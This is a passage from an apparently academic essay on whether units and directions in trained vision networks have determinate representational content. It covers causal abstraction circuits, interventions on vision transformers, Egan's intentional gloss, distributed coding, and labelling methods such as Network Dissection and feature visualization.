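- *C*, the output, is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

Given two diamonds, a smile and a frown, *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 0 and *C* is 0. Given a diamond, a square and two smiles, *B*₁ is 0, *B*₂ is 1 and *C* is again 0. Copying *B*₂ from the second run into the first makes both intermediate variables 1, so *C* becomes 1. The intervention must have transferred the result of comparing the faces rather than the final answer, because *C* was 0 in both original runs.

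A small neural network can implement the circuit. For the first pair, two hidden units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), which are both zero exactly when the inputs match. Their sum, *d*₁, is the size of the difference between the inputs. Two more units do the same for the second pair, giving *d*₂. Two further layers then compute

*y* = max(0, |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂))

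and *y* = 0 counts as "same relation". This is the network that Geiger and colleagues describe, with the negative sign on the last term that the circuit needs. With inputs of 0 or 1, *y* is 0 if both pairs match, and also if neither does, because then the expression is 0 − 1.98. If just one pair matches, *y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Pasting in the second pair's hidden activations from a run where that pair matched changes *d*₂ to 0, and the output changes as the circuit predicts.

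*B*₂ means "these two faces have the same expression" because of its position in the circuit. It is 1 exactly when *A*₃ and *A*₄ are equal, and the circuit needs it to get the right answer. The hidden units that correspond to *B*₂ inherit this content. They meet two of Harding's three conditions for representation because they carry information about whether the expressions match and the network uses that information. The remaining condition is that misrepresentation must be possible.

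All of this assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. If 1 meant "smile" for *A*₃ but "frown" for *A*₄, then *B*₂ = 1 would mean that the expressions differ. We couldn't detect this from the last step of the circuit, because *C* only compares *B*₁ with *B*₂, and its output would mean the same thing if 1 meant "differ" for both. The computation determines how the contents relate to one another, but something else has to supply the contents it starts from.

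Variables are also harder to find in trained networks than in this hand-built one. In earlier work on a network that had learned the same task, Geiger and colleagues could not match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to separate sets of units. They found the circuit only after rotating the activation space, which means treating directions, rather than single units, as the variables.

Allowing more complicated translations soon causes problems. Suppose a circuit compares the shapes, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without a separate step for comparing the faces. We can still recover the result of that comparison, because the faces match exactly when the first comparison agrees with the final answer. Yet few people would say that the circuit contains a state representing matching faces. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025, which shows that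 the problem is general. If any translation is allowed, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided the network is large enough and its layers are roughly one-to-one. A state's role would then give it every content that any of those algorithms assigns to it.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that the network implements all these algorithms but deny that all of them are good explanations. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which a very contrived translation is unlikely to do. This is a sensible standard for choosing a label, but it makes content depend on more than the feature's causal role.

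### Exact models leave no room for error

The hand-built network also shows why an intermediate state can be wrong only relative to a model that doesn't fit perfectly. Let its inputs take values between 0 and 1, so that expressions can differ slightly. Suppose the shapes differ by 1 and the faces by 0.004. Neither pair matches, so the correct output is "same relation", but

*y* = 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004 ≈ 0.002

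which counts as "different relation". The later layers have responded as they would to two matching faces. It is natural to say that the network misrepresented the faces as matching. (One could instead blame the later layers, since the hidden units did respond to the small difference.)

However, another model describes the network exactly. It outputs "same relation" if both differences are zero, or if neither is more than 199 times the other. Under this model, the network followed its usual rule, so its response was not an error. To count the response as an error, we have to prefer the simpler model, in which each pair either matches or doesn't, even though that model predicts the wrong output in this case.

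Geiger and colleagues draw this conclusion about intermediate states in general. They give some reasons to prefer a less exact model. A larger system might tend to correct the output as a mistake, as in Buckner's forward-looking theory. Simpler models may also generalize better to new cases.

For the car detector, the exact model specifies every input that makes the unit fire, so no firing would count as an error. "Car" is much simpler, and under it the unit's response to the cottage is an error. But "windows above wheels" is simple too, and it probably predicts that response better. Preferring simple models explains how a feature could misrepresent something, but it doesn't favour saying that the feature represents a thing in the scene rather than a pattern in the image.

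### Shape, colour and sameness in vision transformers

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for intermediate comparisons of this kind in vision transformers. They drew simple objects on a white background, using 256 combinations of 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the discrimination task, a network is given two objects and must output "same" if they match in both shape and colour. The relational task adds a second pair, and the network must output "same" if both pairs match or neither does, as in Geiger and colleagues' circuit.

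The researchers took networks that already had general training on images and trained them further on 6,400 examples of one task. They also tested the discrimination networks, without further training, on 1,024 realistic computer-generated images of three-dimensional objects on a table. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on every test.

| Earlier training | Discrimination | Relational task | Realistic images |
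|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet categories | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO (a predecessor of DINOv2) | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

A transformer uses attention heads to move information between image patches. In the CLIP network, heads in the first six layers mostly moved information within a single object. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked around the end of this stage, and in the relational task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. Lepori and colleagues call the early stage perceptual and the later one relational. DINOv2 had a similar but less distinct sequence, while DINO and MAE had no clear separation between the stages.

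The researchers used interchange interventions to test what the perceptual stage produces. They started with an image of two objects that differed only in colour, and a second image containing an object with the colour needed to make them match. They then used optimisation to find a part of the rotated activation space that they could copy from the second image to change the colour of one object in the first image but not its shape. The correct answer for both images was "different", so an output of "same" could not come from copying the answer. In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, the procedure worked for colour and shape separately. In CLIP, it did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards (counting from 0). Copying from the wrong object in the second image also did no better than chance, which makes it less likely that the optimisation had merely found a trick for changing the output.

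Lepori and colleagues then looked for the intermediate judgement in the relational task, the counterpart of *B*₁ and *B*₂. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations, to tell whether a pair matched. In CLIP, the probe became highly accurate around layer 5 and stayed so in every later layer. They also took from the probe a direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the "different" direction to the activations for a matching pair reliably changed the network's answer at layer 5, but not in deeper layers. Adding the "same" direction to those for a pair that already matched had little effect.

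The later layers therefore carry information about whether the pair matches, but changing that information there no longer changes the output in the expected way. If indication alone determined content, there would be no reason to treat layer 5 differently from layer 8. On a computational-role view there is a reason, because the state plays the part of *B*₁ or *B*₂ only at layer 5. The intervention also worked well in DINOv2 but much less well in the other networks, including MAE, which still scored 93.4% on the task. A network can evidently do well without a single pair of directions for "same" and "different".

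To test how abstract the comparison is, the researchers replaced the colour or shape activations of both objects with artificial ones, using identical activations for "same" and distinct ones for "different". In CLIP, the comparison often worked on sums of real activations and somewhat less well on averages. It mostly failed on values drawn from the range of real activations and always failed on random numbers. So the network hadn't just memorised particular objects, but it couldn't compare arbitrary activations either.

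Experiments on networks that had not been pretrained give some evidence that both stages matter. Lepori and colleagues trained these networks on only 32 of the shape and colour combinations and added two rewards, one for keeping shape and colour separate and one for attending within objects before comparing them. Accuracy on the relational task was 50.1% with neither reward, 54.4% with only the first and 50.1% with only the second. With both rewards it was 94.1% (another table in the paper gives 91.4%), but only 77.4% on combinations missing from training.

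These experiments support claims about intermediate contents like "these two match". They are weaker evidence about what matches, because the researchers fixed that when they drew the stimuli. "Red", for instance, meant pixels with random values centred on 233 for red, 30 for green and 90 for blue. A network could succeed by comparing colours in the image, without representing a surface's colour under different lights. The realistic images are more demanding, because they show objects at different angles and distances, sometimes partly hidden. CLIP did well on them, but DINOv2 performed at chance despite a similar two-stage pattern of attention. By Geiger and colleagues' point about generalisation, a comparison that fails on new kinds of objects represents at best sameness within a limited domain.

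### Abstraction by pooling

A more radical objection is that no chain of features like this can produce the content of a concept. It is directed at Buckner's 2018 account of abstraction in convolutional networks. Empiricist philosophers had long held that people form general ideas such as "triangle" by noticing what particular triangles have in common and leaving out the differences. They never explained how the mind leaves out the differences, and Buckner thinks convolutional networks contain a mechanism that could do this.

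Buckner's survey *Deep Learning* describes it as a repeated sequence of three operations. The first two, convolution and rectification, produce the activations of units such as line detectors. A max-pooling unit then takes several of these activations and passes on only the largest:

*m* = max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

If a vertical-line detector outputs 0.8 and a horizontal-line detector outputs 0.1, the pooled value is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the two are reversed. The next layer receives the information that there is a line, but not which way it runs. It can then combine lines into angles and pool those in turn. (In most image classifiers, a pooling unit actually compares one detector's responses at neighbouring positions, so it discards location. Networks can merge orientations through their weights instead, as the dog-head pathways do.)

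Buckner notes that this design helps with changes in size, position, pose and rotation, but gives no special advantage with changes in lighting or when one object partly hides another. So pooling doesn't by itself provide the constancy that Schulte's theory needs for surface colour.

### Lopes's regress and circularity arguments

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's account of how the networks work and argues that an old objection to empiricism, from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, therefore applies to them. A red triangle resembles a red square in color and a green triangle in shape. To form the idea of red, one has to group things by the right respect, which here is color. If the network has only similarity to use, that respect can only consist in similarity to earlier examples. But those examples also resemble each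 other in some respects and not others, so the same problem arises for them, and the regress never ends.

A closely related charge is that explaining the concept "red" by similarity is circular. Two similar things are always similar *in some respect*, such as being red, so the explanation already relies on red. Lopes concludes that a convolutional network can represent only something "red-like" or "cat-like". Representing a cat as a member of a kind, or as the same individual as before, requires content that is exactly the same on each occasion.

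"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, proposed treating two images as similar if they produce nearby points in the network's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. Lopes cites the paper as evidence that networks work by similarity.

Lopes proposes to remedy this with a second system, a "language of thought" that has discrete symbols for kinds and the logic of identity, negation and quantifiers. Statistical learning brings the network's cat-like state closer to a stable region, where it triggers the symbol CAT. Lopes adopts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that the symbol then "locks" to the property of being a cat.

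The regress argument is not a convincing objection to a trained network, because the network's weights fix the respect in which its inputs are alike. Take a unit that computes max(0, *R* − *G*), where *R* and *G* are the amounts of red and green in a patch. If *R* is 0.9 and *G* is 0.1 in red patches, and the reverse in green patches, the unit outputs 0.8 for the red triangle and the red square, and 0 for the green triangle. The two red shapes are alike because red exceeds green by more than a certain amount in both, and stating this does not require a list of earlier examples. Such examples influenced the weights during training, but they don't define what the unit computes. Researchers likewise calculate distances between points in AlexNet's last hidden layer afterwards, and the network doesn't use those distances to classify an image.

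Lopes could still say that responding to an exact condition falls short of having a concept. That may be right, and Lepori and colleagues' finding that CLIP's comparison fails on random activations supports it somewhat. But a feature can represent something without being a concept that enters into logical reasoning. The remedy also doesn't solve the distality problem. If the network's cat-like state triggers CAT, any pixels that produce that state will trigger CAT, whether they came from a cat or a good print of one. We would still need to know why the symbol locks to cats instead of cat-like images.

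### Where the chain ends

The car unit depends on units for wheels, which depend on units for curves, and after a limited number of layers this chain ends at the pixels. That is the natural reply to the regress, but Lopes points out that pixel patterns are "not themselves representational". If a feature gets its content from inputs that already have content, the first layer of features can't get any from the pixels, and so the later layers can't get any either.

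One could answer that pixel values do have content, because engineers design cameras so that each value records how much red, green or blue light reached a point on the sensor. The chain would then start with light at the sensor. An edge unit would represent a change in light across the sensor, a curve unit a curved series of such changes, and the car unit a complicated arrangement of them. Each layer can make the arrangement more abstract, and pooling can make it independent of exact position, but it is still an arrangement of light at the sensor, which a car and a perfect print of one could produce equally well.

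A defender might instead start from both the inputs and the outputs. The output units have labels like "minivan", so perhaps the features in the middle have whatever contents best connect light at the sensor with minivans. This strategy works easily in Geiger and colleagues' circuit, because the inputs and the output are about the same faces. In a classifier, the inputs are about light and the outputs are supposedly about vehicles. The content has to change somewhere in between, and the wiring doesn't show where. A high-low frequency detector could be the last feature about the image or the first about the scene with the same weights. The output's content is also in dispute, since training rewarded the network only for matching labels that people chose by looking at the image.

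Causes outside the network could also help determine content. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) developed a theory for networks of this general kind, on which clusters of activation patterns have content. Inputs, outputs and the circumstances in which a cluster developed all help determine its content. On such a theory, a cluster could represent cars partly because cars helped produce it. But photographs of cars and the patterns of light they recorded also helped produce it, so the theory must also explain why the cluster represents cars rather than photographs or patterns of light.

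## The view that there is no determinate content to find

Each theory so far leaves at least two candidates for what a high-low frequency detector represents. A better theory might show which is correct, or there may be no fact about which is correct. Some sceptics conclude that features have content we can't identify, which further evidence might help with. Others conclude that features have no determinate content, in which case further evidence wouldn't help. It is easy to confuse arguments for these two conclusions.

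### Egan's intentional gloss

In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), the philosopher Frances Egan divides an explanation of vision into two parts. The "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps and structures it uses, and the facts about its surroundings that make the function useful. The "intentional gloss" is an informal description that gives the structures everyday contents such as "edge".

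Egan's main example is David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. A mechanism takes in the brightness at each point of an image, smooths it, and calculates how it changes across the image. Sharp changes that occur at several scales usually come from something physical, such as a change in depth, lighting or surface. The output of this calculation is a structure that Marr's theory calls EDGE. Egan points out that a theorist could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17", because its role in the processing identifies it. The name "EDGE" reminds us how the structure helps an animal to see.

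For a high-low frequency detector, the function follows from the approximate formula for its weights, *h*(*c*)·*s*(*p*) + *l*(*c*)·*t*(*p*). Let *F*(*p*) be the total activity of the fine-texture units at position *p*, weighted by their shares *h*, and let *C*(*p*) be the corresponding total for the coarse-texture units. Since the layout *t* is nearly the opposite of *s*, the detector's activation is roughly

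*a* = max(0, Σₚ *s*(*p*)·[*F*(*p*) − *C*(*p*)] + *b*)

Suppose there are just two positions, with *s* = 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and *b* = −0.5. If *F* − *C* is 0.8 on the left and −0.6 on the right, then *a* = 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9. Those values could come from a hummingbird's feathers beside blurred leaves or from a flat printed sheet. If two sharp objects with the same texture give 0.8 on both sides, *a* is 0.

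On Egan's view, this formula and the fact that a lens focuses at one distance would both belong to the theory proper. "Frequency contrast" and "boundary" would be two glosses on that theory. A researcher explaining how the unit works would probably choose "frequency contrast", and one explaining how the classifier finds objects might choose "boundary". Egan treats the frog's prey-detecting state the same way. We might say it represents flies when explaining the frog's place in its environment, but small dark moving things when explaining how its visual system works.

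A gloss must still fit what normally happens when the structure is active and how the system uses it, so "dog" would be a bad gloss for the detector. Egan adds that when a structure's remote causes are too varied, a theorist may prefer a nearer content. The watermarks and the MP3 player might be a reason to do that here.

Whether an activation is an error also depends on the gloss. An activation of 0.9 at the printed sheet is an error only under the gloss "boundary". But Egan recognises one kind of error that doesn't depend on the gloss. She holds that a mechanism's inputs and outputs represent the numbers its function takes and returns, so a faulty chip that produced 0.7 instead of 0.9 would misrepresent the result.

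Egan therefore doesn't reject content altogether, but she denies that anything apart from our explanatory purposes makes "boundary" or "frequency contrast" the detector's real content. On this view, someone who knew the function and the relevant facts about photographs would have nothing further to discover about the detector's content. The linguist Noam Chomsky went further, holding that talk of representing an edge is only informal presentation and has no place in the theory. Egan replies that glosses have a legitimate use because they connect the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain, such as seeing what is where. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026), a review of her 2025 book, presents her position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that representations are useful fictions.

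A commenter on Egan's Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* objects that Egan can't keep the two parts separate, because choosing the relevant correlations already requires some idea of what the system is doing. Egan answers that we describe the ability in terms of representation before we begin explaining it, but the explanation doesn't have to use those terms. This seems right for a classifier, since we can write down its arithmetic and list a unit's correlations without deciding what the unit represents.

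### Duede's argument from distributed coding

Egan's view allows each unit its own gloss, but the philosopher Eamon Duede doubts that individual units are the right things to interpret (*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, 2023).

Duede separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of activity is a representation if it helps a system accomplish something, and he thinks neural networks obviously have representations of this kind. In the relational sense, a model represents a target by resembling or corresponding to it. Some relational models are fine-grained, such as a linear regression in which nearly every variable stands for a particular quantity in the world. Others are highly idealised. For example, physicists have simulated fluids using points on a grid that change in discrete steps. The simulation reproduces large-scale patterns of flow,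 but the grid is not a detailed picture of water.

Duede places deep networks with the idealised models. People interpret a network's inputs and outputs as standing for things in the world, so the network as a whole represents its target. But he sees no good reason to believe that its units or layers represent separate aspects of that target. (*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) doubts even the claim about whole networks, on the grounds that researchers usually skip the interpretive work that makes something a scientific representation.)

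Later layers seem to build complex contents out of simpler ones, which is one reason to disagree with Duede. He replies that this argument assumes the simpler contents exist. He compares the layers to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which preserves information about the orchard but represents the painting. By that reasoning, a layer would represent the layer before it and not the scene.

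His argument from distributed coding goes roughly like this:

1. In a fully distributed network, every unit takes part in representing every content, even when its output is zero.
2. Changing one weight, adding one training example or simply training again changes what each unit contributes to every content.
3. Any content that a single unit had would therefore be arbitrary or highly contingent.
4. So we have no good reason to assign specific contents to single units.

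The second premise is true only to a degree. High-low frequency detectors also appeared in three other networks with different designs and weights. Retraining may change every weight in a network without changing the kinds of units it contains.

The first premise suggests that editing a feature should affect everything a little, but some experiments have found much more specific effects. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. They identified units whose activity matched the trees in the pictures, then set those units to zero. The more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. Switching off certain other units removed faults such as greyish-violet smudges. Lepori and colleagues' edits, which changed an object's colour in a vision transformer but not its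 shape, were similarly specific.

These results are good evidence that coding is not fully distributed in every network, but they don't refute Duede's conclusion. In a fine-grained model, most of the parts have a meaning, and a few dozen interpretable units among thousands would fall well short of that. The edits also show what the units do, which is representation in the functional sense that Duede already accepts. They don't show that the units correspond to trees in the world as well as to tree-shaped regions of a picture.

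This limits how much Duede's conclusion matters to the dispute about content. He cites Dretske, Millikan and Neander as theorists of the functional sense, so their theories could be correct about a unit even if he is right about the relational sense. He concludes that we lack reason to believe in separate contents for units, not that there are none. His premises about distributed coding would support the stronger claim if they held without exception.

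### What activation studies can establish

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben questions the evidence that single units represent human concepts, though he thinks networks probably learn some of these concepts. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. The philosopher Tim Räz has pointed out that the example images that define a concept in some tests may fit several concepts.

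Freiesleben looks most closely at a 2017 study by Bau and colleagues, which compared the regions where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled "airplane", "grass" and so on. The score was the area where the two regions overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. Freiesleben objects that the study counted scores as low as 0.04 as matches, and that even its best examples scored no more than about 0.3. If the two regions are the same size, they share about 8% of their area at a score of 0.04 and about 46% at 0.3, so 0.3 is not as weak a match as it sounds.

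Freiesleben also reports that in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected categories by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, and counts this against the claim that these units represent airplanes.

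That inference is weaker than his criticism of the scores. Removing one kidney may have little effect on a person's health, even though both kidneys filter blood. If 37 units have similar functions, removing one should make little difference, and testing whether the group matters would require removing all of them. Freiesleben's argument therefore shows at most that researchers haven't identified what these units represent. It gives no reason to think that the units, or the groups they belong to, represent nothing.

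His two conditions also leave open the choice between near and remote contents. In ordinary photographs, a high-low frequency detector is active at many boundaries, and removing it could make the network worse at finding them. The detector could therefore meet both conditions for the content "boundary" without representing boundaries.

Boge suggests that a feature can be a "functional concept proxy" without being the concept itself. Such a proxy plays the same causal roles as the concept in a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. For example, the tree units play the role of the concept "tree" when the network draws trees.

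Boge uses the smudges to argue that such units are only proxies. People who learn about bedrooms don't learn to connect beds with greyish-violet smudges, but the generating network apparently did. He thinks it more plausible that the network exploits correlations between pixel patterns, and concludes that these patterns "are not contentful representations". He says he hasn't definitively settled whether networks have concepts.

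The smudges aren't enough to show that the network's features have no content. If the network has learned how patterns of pixels go together, its features may represent those patterns (the image-pattern candidate). A faulty connection between beds and smudges might show that the network lacks the concept of a bed, but a feature can represent something without being a concept.

Boge's other main idea, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, is a clear case of unknown content. A network succeeds by picking up a genuine regularity for which no human has a concept. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Freiesleben similarly speculates that most useful concepts are ones humans lack. A researcher who chose the best match from a list of familiar labels would then mislabel such a feature, even though there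 was something for it to represent.

### The realist's argument from success

Realists can reply to all these sceptics that labels often support correct predictions. A researcher can predict that switching off a group of units labelled "tree" will remove trees from a picture, or use the label "dog head" to predict how a unit will respond to new photographs. The simplest explanation for this success seems to be that the labels are correct.

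In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into ordinary realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that the deflationists' arguments, if sound, favor eliminativism, because they give us reason to think that some forms of cognition have no content.

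Egan has a good answer to the argument from success, at least for the frequency detector. The label "boundary" works on new photographs because the unit computes a frequency contrast and lenses blur backgrounds. The same two facts also predict where the label fails, as on the printed sheet, and we could predict nothing more by adding that the unit really represents boundaries.

The answer is less convincing for the unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. Egan's examples are functions that mathematicians already understood, such as vector subtraction, but nobody has a comparably simple formula for this unit. The label is the best short theory we have of what the unit does, so calling it a gloss on some other theory is odd.

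Egan could say that the theory proper includes the unit's correlation with dog heads, and that we can state this correlation without calling it representation. But then she is close to a realist such as Shea, who bases content on explanatory correlations of this kind. They would still disagree when two correlations explain a system's performance equally well. Egan would let the researcher's purpose decide, while a realist would have to find a tiebreaker or accept that the content is indeterminate.

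Two glosses can also differ in how well they predict the detector's behavior, even if each suits a different purpose. Suppose a researcher blurred the sharp side of an object's outline but left the outline visible. The formula implies that the detector would stop firing, which "frequency contrast" predicts but "boundary" does not.

### Different standards in different fields

Some of these disagreements arise because the word "representation" has different standards attached to it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review its use in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and distinguish three levels:

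- **Information.** An internal state represents whatever it carries information about. Computer scientists often use the word this way, calling any hidden layer a representation of the input. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study which stimuli a cell responds to.
- **Usability.** The information must also be relevant to a task, or in a form that later stages could use. A common test in neuroscience and machine learning is whether a simple linear decoder can recover it.
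- **Use.** The state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. Many philosophers require this, as do some neuroscientists, and interpretability researchers increasingly test for it by intervening on networks.

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought at one level but published claims at a lower one, and none reported the reverse.

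At the level of information, content is normally indeterminate. Baker and colleagues say that a cell in the primary visual cortex could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a small piece of texture all at once. The same would be true of a high-low frequency detector, so we would have no way to identify its errors. At the level of usability, we can call a response an error only after choosing a task and a type of decoder, and two researchers who choose differently can assign different contents without contradicting each other. Evidence of use may not settle the content either, as the continuing dispute over the frog's prey-detecting state shows.

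Freiesleben requires both information and use, so he can reject a label that a computer scientist would accept, even if they agree on every measurement. Baker and colleagues think this variety makes it much less important to ask whether brains or machines *really* have representations. We can still ask whether a system has the structure that a claim at one of these levels attributes to it.

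## How methods label a feature within one layer

Researchers seldom choose a theory of content before labelling a feature, but their labelling method commits them to part of one because it determines what counts as a match between a feature and a label. Most methods label a feature by what accompanies its high activation, in line with the indication view. A few also measure how the feature affects the network's output.

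### Network Dissection

The overlap scores that Freiesleben criticised come from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a method that matches single units with labels automatically. Bau and colleagues first assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, which are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures or colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, though scene and texture labels cover whole images. The procedure for each unit is:

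1. Record the unit's activation *a* at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold *T* that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, so that P(*a* > *T*) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge the map of activations to the size of the image and mark the region *M* where it reaches *T*.
4. Compare *M* with the region *L* that carries the label for a concept.

The score is the intersection over union, with both sums running over the images:

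IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed the threshold, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

This score combines the two probabilities that matter on the indication view. Let *p* be the share of the unit's region that lies inside the labelled region, which estimates P(S | R), and let *r* be the share of the labelled region that the unit covers, which estimates P(R | S). Then

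IoU = 1 / (1/*p* + 1/*r* − 1)

If a unit marks 100 pixels, people marked 300 as "bus", and 60 pixels are in both regions, then *p* is 0.6, *r* is 0.2 and the score is about 0.18. A unit whose region lies entirely on buses passes the 0.04 cut-off if it covers more than 4% of their area. A unit that covers every bus completely also passes if more than 4% of its region is on buses.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an expanded version of the study, compares human descriptions of units with Network Dissection's labels in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. People described each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other people checked the descriptions. For each layer, the table shows how many units had descriptions that passed this check, and how often raters accepted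 the human descriptions and Network Dissection's labels for those units.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
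| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection's label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. But for some units, people named an object where Network Dissection named a pattern, or the reverse. People labelled one unit in layer 4 "windows", while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". For another unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method gave "crosswalk".

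The scores can't settle such disagreements, because Bau and colleagues test each label only on images annotated for the same kind of concept. They test "chequered" on images with texture annotations, and "windows" on photographs in which people marked objects or parts. If the unit fires at a window in a street scene without texture annotations, its score for "chequered" doesn't fall.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an ImageNet AlexNet further on scenes and relabelled the units in its last convolutional layer. The labels stayed the same for 139 units and changed for 117. Among the units whose labels changed, 47 kept responding to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to a similar colour, but only 13 to a similar type of object. One unit switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. For many of these units, shape, texture or colour was evidently a more stable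 description than object type, although retraining may have changed what some of them represent.

Another limitation is that the best label on a list can still be wrong. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best of a limited set of hypotheses need not be true. None of Broden's six categories covers boundaries between objects or frequency contrasts, so a high-low frequency detector would get either no label or the name of something else.

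### Gale and colleagues' tests of "object detectors"

Even when the right label is on the list, a unit may be a poor detector of the thing it names. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They compared several measures of a unit's selectivity for a class A:

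- **Precision** is the share of the unit's 60 most activating images that belong to A. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this exceeded 0.75.
- **Class-conditional mean activation selectivity** (CCMAS) is (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other), where μ_A is the mean activation for images in A and μ_other is the mean for all other images.
- **Recall at perfect precision** is the share of images in A that activate the unit more than every image outside A does.
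- **Maximum informedness** is the highest value, over all thresholds, of the share of A above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1.

Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, which gives it a precision of 0.98, and its CCMAS is 0.92. However, those 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the collection, and 72 monarch images don't activate the unit. Informedness peaks at 0.82, and at the threshold that produces this peak, about 99% of the images above the threshold show something other than a monarch.

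That last figure partly reflects how rare monarchs are. Suppose the unit exceeds the threshold for 94% of monarchs and 12% of other images, which gives an informedness of 0.82. It then fires on roughly 1,200 monarchs and 86,000 other images. If the collection had equal numbers of monarchs and other images, 89% of the images it fires on would be monarchs.

Recall at perfect precision is also a strict measure, since one odd photograph can sharply lower it. Still, the highest value that Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet's hidden layers was only 0.08, for another unit that seemed to detect monarchs. At least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

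They also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". In an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), the unit with the highest overlap score for buses was on average about three times as active on images of buses as on other images. Yet none of its 100 most activating images came from ImageNet's bus categories. Some of those images may have contained a bus in the background, but that seems unlikely to explain all of them.

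Gale and colleagues conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with the object. This is good evidence against the object labels if a feature represents what its activation indicates. It is weaker evidence on a consumer-based view, under which the call of Papineau's cautious monkeys represents eagles even though they give 49 false alarms for every eagle. To defend the label "monarch" on that view, a researcher would have to show that later layers use the unit to recognise monarchs.

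### Feature visualization

Feature visualization, which Schubert and colleagues used on the high-low frequency detectors, doesn't need a list of concepts. At each step, the optimiser changes the image **x** to raise the unit's activation *a*:

**x** ← **x** + ε ∇*a*(**x**)

where ε is a small step size and ∇*a*(**x**) lists how quickly *a* would rise with each pixel value. Plain optimisation often ends in uninterpretable noise, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking images. Räz warns that this preference can introduce artefacts.

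The method assumes that a unit represents whatever excites it most. This is close to the indication view with P(R | S) as the measure, since it doesn't matter how common the pattern that excites the unit is. The result is always an arrangement of pixels. If it looks like a dog's head, a person still has to decide whether the unit represents dogs' heads or images that look like them.

People often can't recognise anything in optimised images. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 optimised images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59.3% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer. Even when volunteers agreed on an object for a unit in that layer, it matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph only about a third of the time.

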